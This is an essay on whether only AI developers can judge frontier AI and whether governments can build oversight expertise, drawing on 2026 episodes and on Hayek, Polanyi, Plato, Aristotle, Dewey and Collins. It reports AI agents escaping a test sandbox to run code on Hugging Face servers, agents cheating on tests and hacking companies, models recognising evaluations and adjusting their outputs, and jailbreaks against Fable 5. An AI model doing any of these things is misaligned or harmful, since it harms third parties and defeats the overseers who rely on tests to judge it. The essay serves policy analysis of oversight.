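# Whether only insiders are qualified to judge a technology, and whether governments can build the expertise to oversee AI

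## What the claim says and who has made it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) know more about their own systems than anyone else. Some technologists conclude that only insiders, the people who build the technology or work for the firms that do, understand it well enough to set its limits, and that governments will get it wrong if they try. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chairman, made this claim bluntly in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

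In April 2023 Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that any government action then would be "clumsy", since "very few" officials understood the technology, as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). He preferred to let the industry "try to get its act together". He went further in an interview that NBC's *Meet the Press* broadcast five weeks later, on 14 May. He said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", since "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible", and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The technology news site Futurism quoted the remarks, and the programme's own post from that day confirms the sentence about the "non-industry person".

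That sentence is narrower than the claim people use it to support. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, took Schmidt to mean that nobody outside the industry could say what the reasonable boundaries of AI are or where to put them. But Schmidt was talking about what is possible, which is a factual question. Where the boundaries should go is a further question, though he moved straight from one to the other. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that the United States put $40 billion into developing the technology. His time there could count as first-hand evidence for his low opinion of official expertise, or as a counterexample to it.

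Schmidt's tone changed within the year. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries agreed a declaration on AI risks. Afterwards, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, Schmidt praised the summit's "very sensible guidelines" and credited the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but called the collective effort so far "not enough".

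### Frontier models, evaluations and regulators

A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The dispute over who should judge AI mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the 2023 announcement of an industry body, uses the term only for models that outperform the most advanced existing ones. The safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024 also cover models that match them, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. The voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) treated GPT-4 and Claude 2 as the frontier. Both are now far behind it, so anyone who learns to judge one generation of models has to keep learning as new ones appear.

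An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To measure hacking ability, a tester might give the model ordinary security tools and a simulated company network, then record how far it gets over many attempts. To test a safeguard, the tester asks for something the model should refuse and keeps rephrasing the request until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. Practitioners call this adversarial testing red-teaming. Outsiders can do it too if the developer gives them access to the model, which is called pre-deployment access when it comes before release. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

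A government can employ skilled evaluators and still have no regulator, because a regulator also writes rules, checks whether firms comply, and enforces the rules on those that do not, usually with fines or orders. These jobs require different knowledge. A legislator needs only a modest grasp of machine learning to write a rule that developers must report serious incidents, but an official checking a developer's assurance that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon needs much more. Enforcement depends above all on legal power, and the June order creates none. NPR quoted the order's statement that nothing in the testing scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Binding rules would have to come from Congress.

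### The self-policing pact of September 2026

During 2026 developers repeatedly disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had broken into other organisations' systems. In September Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for the industry to slow down. Trump refused two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

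On 29 September, Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters afterwards, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promises to set up internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to assign an internal team to make sure the controls work. Each also promises to bring in an "independent external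 auditor" and have a board committee read the auditors' reports.

Under the accord, each company designs its own controls, and an auditor that the company takes on as a partner checks them. Unlike regulation, the accord has no enforcer, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

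Developers had already made voluntary promises of this kind in July 2023, when they agreed to internal and external red-teaming. They intended those commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 signatories said only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

Founders and investors liked the hands-off approach, mostly for commercial reasons. At Tech Week in San Francisco the following week, speakers at one crowded event expected it to raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). One panelist pointed to a US defence budget of $1 trillion, $13.5 billion of it for autonomous systems and AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed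 the approach more on principle, as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", though one that left questions of governance open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

Critics objected to how much freedom the pact leaves companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said it lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the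 consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. A critic could make any of these objections without knowing more about AI than the companies do.

### Other reasons for keeping government out

Only some supporters of self-policing base their case on officials' lack of knowledge. One way to identify them is to imagine that the government hired several hundred of the best AI researchers and gave them full access to every frontier model. Objections based on official ignorance would no longer be persuasive, but most of the others would still apply.

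Trump has made both kinds of argument. After the September lunch he said it was "very hard" to have somebody "get into these models", because "They're very complex", which is a looser version of Schmidt's point. Earlier the same day he had said "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, as Kinnard reported in *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). This argument is about growth, and it applies to expert regulators as much as to ignorant ones, perhaps more. In May he had declined to sign an earlier version of the testing order because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That reason does not depend on what officials understand either.

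Schmidt's own remarks also mix different arguments. In 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in AI development because "it will simply benefit China", and he complained to NBC that governments always write premature regulation "in a restrictive way". That complaint is about how governments behave, which might not change even if officials were better informed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dispute how much there is to regulate, having played down the danger of runaway AI.

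Not all insiders hold this claim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a frontier developer published a blueprint that would override state AI laws but also strengthen the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as its "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models. The company would have little reason to ask for a stronger testing centre if it thought no official could understand its models.

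Some outsiders have made rules anyway. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws defended the need to act by citing agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They argued that if researchers cannot reliably stop their own models from going rogue, much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk. They did not claim to understand models better than developers do. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, stated that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of these risks alone, a position at odds with both pure self-policing and pure state control.

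### The claim in four steps

Schmidt never laid his argument out in order, but his remarks and Trump's fit a common form:

1. Judging AI takes specialised knowledge.
2. Only insiders have that knowledge.
3. Outsiders cannot acquire it in time.
4. So insiders should set the limits.

The opening step supports the conclusion only if specialised knowledge of AI settles most of what goes into setting a limit. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Its staff were well placed to judge how good the model is at this, which is a technical question. Banks and hospitals know better how fast they can repair their systems. Somebody also has to decide how much risk of a break-in the public should accept in exchange for the model's benefits, and skill in training models doesn't answer that question. The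 opening step is therefore true of only part of the judgement. That part includes Schmidt's "what's possible" but little of his "reasonable boundaries".

The claim that only insiders have the knowledge assumes that they do have it and that it exists nowhere else. Schmidt himself cast doubt on the first assumption in April 2023, when he said that large language models have "emergent behavior we don't understand" as they grow, and that companies might "rush to release without knowing what we're doing". After the September 2026 lunch, Amodei said that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". But insiders can be ignorant and still know more than any official, which is a stronger argument for the claim. The second assumption is doubtful because "insider" describes where someone works, and people keep their knowledge when they leave. Robinson became an outsider the day he left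 OpenAI, but presumably still knew what he had learned there. The assumption holds only if the knowledge that matters stays in the firm, as unpublished test results do, or goes out of date very quickly.

The third step also depends on speed. It holds only if hiring, training and access to models could not bring an outside body up to the necessary standard before decisions are due. Schmidt's April version was modest, since "today" and "very few" describe a shortage that a government could remedy. "There's no way", in May, sounds more like a permanent barrier, and a single government team that learned to test frontier models competently would refute it. The claim that there is too little time is harder to dismiss. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a congressional task force on AI, Duball reported. Robinson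 agreed about the pace, saying that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", but saw it as a reason for law. Developers also control much of the timetable, and if they can wait for their own safety work to finish, they can in principle wait for someone else's. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

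Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because insiders may know where a limit should go without wanting to put it there. The argument also needs the premise that insiders will use their knowledge for the public's benefit, or at least that their self-interest will do less damage than an outsider's ignorance. Schmidt himself has given good reasons to doubt this. In remarks published by MIT Sloan, he asked how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to agree on a list of rules. Elsewhere he described social media as an experiment that showed revenue and engagement goals are sometimes "not consistent with our democratic values" (GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, raised the same worry about the September pact, telling NPR it was crucial that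 the leading labs' intentions match the broader public interest. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise treats the orientation of the labs' decisions as something policy has to secure.

Good intentions among staff would not be enough either, because the people who know the most in a firm may not make the decisions. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The report also said that executives had pressed for faster testing. By that account, other insiders overruled employees who had judged the danger well.

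The missing premise is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. To trust insiders to set the limits, the public needs some way to tell whether they have done so honestly. If outsiders cannot understand the technology, they cannot check this and have to take the insiders' word for it. Someone who accepted the first three steps could just as reasonably conclude that developers should hold back any model that nobody outside the firm can assess.

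## What insiders know that regulators do not

One easy answer to Schmidt is that governments can hire people who understand AI. A stronger argument for leaving the judgement to industry is that some of the knowledge that matters cannot be transferred from the people who have it to regulators in Washington or Brussels, however able those regulators are. Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi each developed a version of this idea in the mid-twentieth century, though neither was writing about AI.

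### Dispersed and tacit knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Use of Knowledge in Society* in 1945 as an attack on central economic planning. He granted that a well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. These facts change constantly, and a planner who asks for them gets statistics, which lump together cases that differ in ways that matter. Hayek thought prices conveyed this knowledge better. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

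Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the local, shifting information needed for finely tuned rules, so they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". For example, an engineer may know that last week's version of a safety filter blocks too many questions from nurses, or that one large customer has connected the model to its payroll. By the time a regulator had collected such facts from every developer, many would be out of date.

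This is a good argument against a regulator that tries to specify everything in advance, but a weaker one for letting insiders set the limits. A developer whose model serves hundreds of millions of people is also a kind of central authority, and it cannot know what each bank or hospital knows about its own systems. Prices don't supply that knowledge either, since the victim of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer whose model helped the attacker. Dickinson, a law professor, recommends leaving the judgement to courts rather than industry, with courts applying general law on fraud, contract and injury to AI as cases arise. Courts can do that without forecasting the technology, but they need evidence of what a particular system did.

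Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, described a different obstacle. Hayek's shipper could tell a planner about the half-empty vessel, and the only problem is that too many shippers have too much to tell. Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the speed. Physicists can state the rule, but most cyclists have never heard of it and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

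Testing an AI model takes a good deal of this know-how. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated company network, and it fails all forty times. The model may lack the skill, or it may have misread a tool's output, lost track of a long task, or stopped early because of a badly worded instruction, in which case a small change to the set-up could let it succeed. A manual can list the usual causes, but it takes practice to tell from a transcript which one is at work, and a tester without that practice may declare a dangerous model harmless. Engineers face similar judgements when a model's error suddenly jumps during training. They can wait for it to settle, or go back to a saved copy and skip some of the data, and a wrong guess can waste days of expensive computing.

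A government can acquire tacit knowledge, but it takes time. Polanyi thought that such knowledge passes by example from master to apprentice, so a government can hire practitioners or have its own staff work beside them. Officials may not need all of it, since questioning a practitioner competently (which sociologists call interactional expertise) requires less of it than doing the work (contributory expertise).

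### Seven sources of advantage

A claimant trying to prove that an AI system caused harm is in much the same position as a regulator with no right to inspect. Both face information asymmetry, where one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies AI lawsuits and identifies seven sources of this asymmetry. The first two columns below follow the paper's list, and the third adds how an outside body might make up each deficit.

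| Source | What it covers | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity, its outputs, or a connection for querying it | Legal order or contract |
| Data | Training text, human feedback, benchmark questions | Legal order or contract, subject to privacy and trade secrecy |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions and of how the organisation works | Legal order or contract, if someone wrote it down |
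| Logs | Traces of how the system behaves in use | Legal order or contract, if the firm kept them |
| Expertise | The skill to build and test systems and to challenge technical claims | Recruitment and years of practice |
| Compute | Processing power for tests or retraining | Money, or an allocation from the firm |
| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analysing models | Partly by contract, though staff must learn to use them |

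A law, a contract or a budget could therefore provide most of the items on the list, and only expertise has to develop slowly. An outsider doesn't need every item, because one form of access can often replace another. Cen and colleagues give the example of a claimant with limited access to a model, who could partly compensate with fuller documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests.

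Expertise still affects how useful the other items are. In its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, *The New York Times* wanted to find its articles in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search the data on two virtual machines, but OpenAI knew far better how to search it than they did. The *Times* side had spent more than 150 hours on the search when the programs and results on one machine were lost. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the other side had handled the machine. OpenAI has since agreed to do more of the searching itself, looking for web addresses and six-word sequences that the newspapers supply, though this method can miss paraphrased articles.

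Courts' experience with DNA software, however, suggests that skilled outsiders can find a program's flaws if they can see its code. A program called FST estimated how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. After a federal court ordered the release of its source code, an audit found that the program left out some weakly informative stretches of DNA. Its published method did not disclose this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts have mostly refused such access to a similar program, TrueAllele, declining to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the two sides fought over its code. Cen and colleagues call this problem a Catch-22, because a claimant cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would provide. A legislature could remove that obstacle without knowing anything about DNA or machine learning.

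### Models used only inside a developer

A regulator can ask for access only to a model it knows about. Once a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors compare their own models with it, so an attentive official can learn a lot by following what they report. Officials have no such reports to follow when a model stays inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

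Such systems can also be riskier than the versions customers see. Developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Developers now rely heavily on these systems. Amodei has reported that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use or plan to use AI to help design its successors.

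Recent laws only partly deal with the problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, state laws on frontier developers, mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that they don't define the key trigger word, "extensively", and that they require confidential summaries of risk without the underlying test data. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The European Union's AI Act seems broader, since a company can trigger it by putting a system into service for its own use. However, the provider decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a fresh assessment.

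All of this is avoidable. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they begin testing. Developers' most complete advantage over regulators is their knowledge of their own internal models, and it has little to do with how difficult the subject is.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped what was supposed to be an isolated environment and executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). The agents ran on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. People outside OpenAI might never have heard about the incident if the agents had stayed on the company's own machines.

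### The price of catching up

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the breach and wrote a 91-page report. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI innovation and law programme at the University of Texas School of Law, told a panel that the two organisations had worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from OpenAI. He fears a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford computing can do the research that holds developers to account. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a total operating budget of $15 million, so the credits for this one investigation were worth nearly 3% of it. An outside body that cannot pay for its own computing is short of money and also has an incentive problem,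 because it has to ask the firm it is studying for help.

Technical experts are even scarcer. Frazier told Axios that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, and blamed the government for failing to recruit and keep technical staff from the outset. The figure is consistent with Schmidt's "very few", but it measures where graduates choose to work, and a testing centre would need only a small fraction of them.

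### Forecasts of AI progress

If insiders know more, they should be better at predicting AI progress. The head of an AI company sees results from unreleased models, and so already knows some of what others have to predict.

If company leaders turned out to forecast AI progress better than outsiders, that would count in their favour, but it would be hard to interpret. When progress is fast, anyone who always expects fast progress will look accurate, and chief executives raising money have reason to sound confident. Only a period of slow progress could show whether they were knowledgeable or just optimistic. They also influence some of what they predict, revenue most directly. And good forecasts would be evidence only about their grasp of Schmidt's "what's possible", not about their ability to decide which safeguards are adequate. The US government and two developers disagreed about which safeguards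 were adequate in June 2026.

### The Fable and Mythos restrictions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners to defend software, and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards.

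*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on accounts from people on several sides to reconstruct what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after five o'clock, a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By ten that evening it had taken both models offline for everyone.

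Anthropic thought the government's evidence was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt new releases across the industry.

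Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could also write such code, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside specialists who had not built Fable were able to judge the evidence, and they reached the same conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved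 customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, joined other specialists in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and have the analysis re-examined.

Officials' complaints went beyond the jailbreak itself. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied the refusal in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the company maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Trust was already low. *The Washington Post* reported that the administration had agreed to a list of 111 organisations that could use the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean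 telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

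### The review of OpenAI's Sol

OpenAI tried to avoid a similar clash. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and Altman met White House officials in early June. The company was ready to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it opened Sol, the strongest version, to only about 20 partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that it fell short of the company's risk threshold.

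CAISI reviewed GPT-5.6, with involvement from Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, made what Altman called "many changes", and put the model on general release on 9 July. According to 杨's summary of a Bloomberg report, *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, OpenAI and Anthropic both considered the government's measures too heavy for the actual security risk. In public, however, Altman called the process "very productive".

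Later that month Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The breach makes the officials' caution look more reasonable than it did in June, and OpenAI's confidence look less reasonable. But it began with a test inside OpenAI, so a list of approved customers could not have prevented it.

### Expertise, procedure or policy

The people who made the Fable decision seem to have lacked some expertise. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite describe officials insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists consider impossible at present. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, does not oversee AI testing, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the administration was losing technical knowledge as people left. But the government as a whole had some expertise. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch,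 and CAISI's researchers were able to assess them afterwards.

The dispute was also about policy. Anthropic tested whether this jailbreak made attackers more capable, but those tests could not settle which foreign firms should have access to a model as strong as Mythos, or how much risk from imperfect safeguards the country should accept. Officials who understood jailbreaks perfectly might still have wanted tighter limits than Anthropic did.

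The lack of set procedures explains more of what happened than either of these. Nobody had settled how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, who decides, or how long a company has to respond. It was also unclear whether companies needed the government's permission. OpenAI waited for the government to finish, but a White House official then insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

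One source told Axios that an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks might have averted the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could discover the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. With Amazon's report and a few days, CAISI could have checked that itself before Lutnick's letter went out, by trying the same requests on models already on public sale.

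## Whether building a technology makes someone the best judge of it

The outside specialists who reviewed Amazon's jailbreak could tell how little it added to what attackers already had, even though they had not built Fable. Schmidt treats making a thing and judging it as the same ability, so his argument almost rules out reviewers like them. Greek philosophers were already debating whether the maker of a thing is its best judge in the fourth century BC, using flutes and dinners as examples.

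### Users and makers

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that although the cobbler and the smith make a horse's reins and bit, only the horseman knows what they should be like, because he uses them. Similarly, a flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker follows those orders. Socrates reasons that how good any tool is depends on the use it is for. The maker can have correct beliefs about flutes, but only by listening to the player, who knows.

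This separates the question of how a thing works from the question of whether it is good, which Schmidt treated as one. But Plato's user is a trained musician, not just anyone who buys a flute, and Plato did not want the public in charge. Elsewhere in the same dialogue, he gives government to philosophers. Paul Shorey, who translated the passage, added a counterexample from Coleridge in a footnote: a groom knows more about horses than his master does. A developer's staff can likewise know more about a model than its customers do, because they may watch it for months, in more situations than any one customer will meet.

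Aristotle made a more democratic case in the *Politics*, in reply to an objection close to Schmidt's, that only someone who could heal a patient can judge whether a doctor has done it well, so doctors should answer only to doctors. He replied that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The householder judges a house better than the builder does, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. He also thought that ordinary people could together judge as well as experts, provided they were not "utterly degraded". He used these arguments to defend letting ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account, though he thought it dangerous to let such citizens hold the highest offices.

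A guest can judge a feast because they can taste most of what matters about it. But they can't taste salmonella, and if they fall ill two days later, they may blame something else. Similarly, the householder may not notice asbestos or connect it to a later illness.

Many of the harms that AI could do would be hard for any one user to notice. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one conversation in a million. Someone who has a thousand conversations with it has about a 0.1% chance of getting such advice, and may not recognise that it is wrong. A service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would give about a hundred such answers daily, so whoever holds the logs could find the pattern. The developer's advantage here comes from keeping the logs rather than from having built the model.

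In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. The maker's expertise is needed, but only after the wearer has identified the problem. Dewey worried that experts who govern become a separate class and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. He thought the public had to be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for its common concerns, but did not have to carry out technical investigations itself.

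AI often harms people who never use it, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Dewey's theory includes these people, since he thought people form a public when others' dealings have serious indirect effects on them. He also saw that they may be unable to trace those effects to their source. Being harmed doesn't give them that skill, so they need someone who has it.

### How much an overseer has to understand

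In his reply to the doctors, Aristotle also said that an educated person who had studied medicine without practising it could judge medical work as well as the professionals. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have given a modern account of what this person knows. Their 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, introduced the distinction between interactional expertise (being able to discuss a field competently) and contributory expertise (being able to do its work).

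Interactional expertise is hard to acquire. Collins spent nearly ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. After that he could pass as one of them in a test where judges compared written answers, though the test left out mathematical questions. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, whose detectors are four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the big detectors would need in order to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could introduce new noise, though he thought this was a problem to be solved by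 hard work and not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins could not have built LIGO, but he asked the kind of question an overseer needs to ask. If a developer reports that its model failed every attempt to hack a test network, an examiner should ask whether the model had the same tools and as much time as it will have when customers use it. An examiner can ask that, and notice an evasive answer, without being able to train a model. Collins and Evans point out that science already depends on this ability. Managers of technical projects rely on it, as do reviewers of scientific papers and grant applications.

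A tester who has to work out why a model failed forty times needs contributory expertise, which means being able to do the work as well as talk about it. But the work here is testing, which is a different job from training models, and a person can learn it without working for a developer. Someone who trains models for a living may know very little about network security or virology, so a developer that wants to test for those dangers has to bring in other specialists too.

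Collins and Evans deliberately set a high standard for interactional expertise. One of their tests is whether a person knows which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Others in the field ignored it, but someone who only read the journals would not have known that. Collins and Evans think that the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism lacked this kind of knowledge. The parents had watched their children closely and had more at stake than anyone, but they could not determine from this what had caused the symptoms.

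Sometimes scientists, too, need to learn the language of another field. Collins and Evans revisited Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, whose land was contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers had contributory expertise in sheep farming, and the scientists advising them needed enough interactional expertise to understand what the farmers knew. Similarly, engineers who set limits on a model for hospitals need to understand what nurses tell them.

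### Models that recognise tests

An overseer who questions developers well still relies on test results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that interactional expertise "starts to run out" when AI systems can game their tests. Rost compared six ways of governing technology, from the oversight of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a trade secret, but it is simple enough for any trained reviewer to assess once the company has to disclose it. In research that Rost cites, however, frontier models detected evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. Even an evaluator with a model's weights and training logs may be unable to predict how it will behave in use.

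This is a serious problem for outside overseers, but it also undermines the insiders' claim, because an engineer who helped train the model gets the same misleading test results. The engineer may have better tools and a feel for how the model behaved during training, which could help. But if Rost is right about what full access fails to reveal, building the model doesn't reveal it either, and a developer that cannot verify its model's behaviour has no special authority to call the model safe.

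Rost also suggests that some kinds of control are possible without much understanding. A regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works inside, if the law gives it that power. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can recall medical devices. But a regulator still needs evidence to know when to use such a power, and a model that games its tests makes that evidence harder to get.

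The wider pattern in Rost's study is tentative. Rost did all the ratings alone, and six cases are too few to show whether weaker oversight resulted from more capable systems or from newer institutions with less power. The problem of models recognising tests does not depend on those ratings.

### Choosing between insiders who disagree

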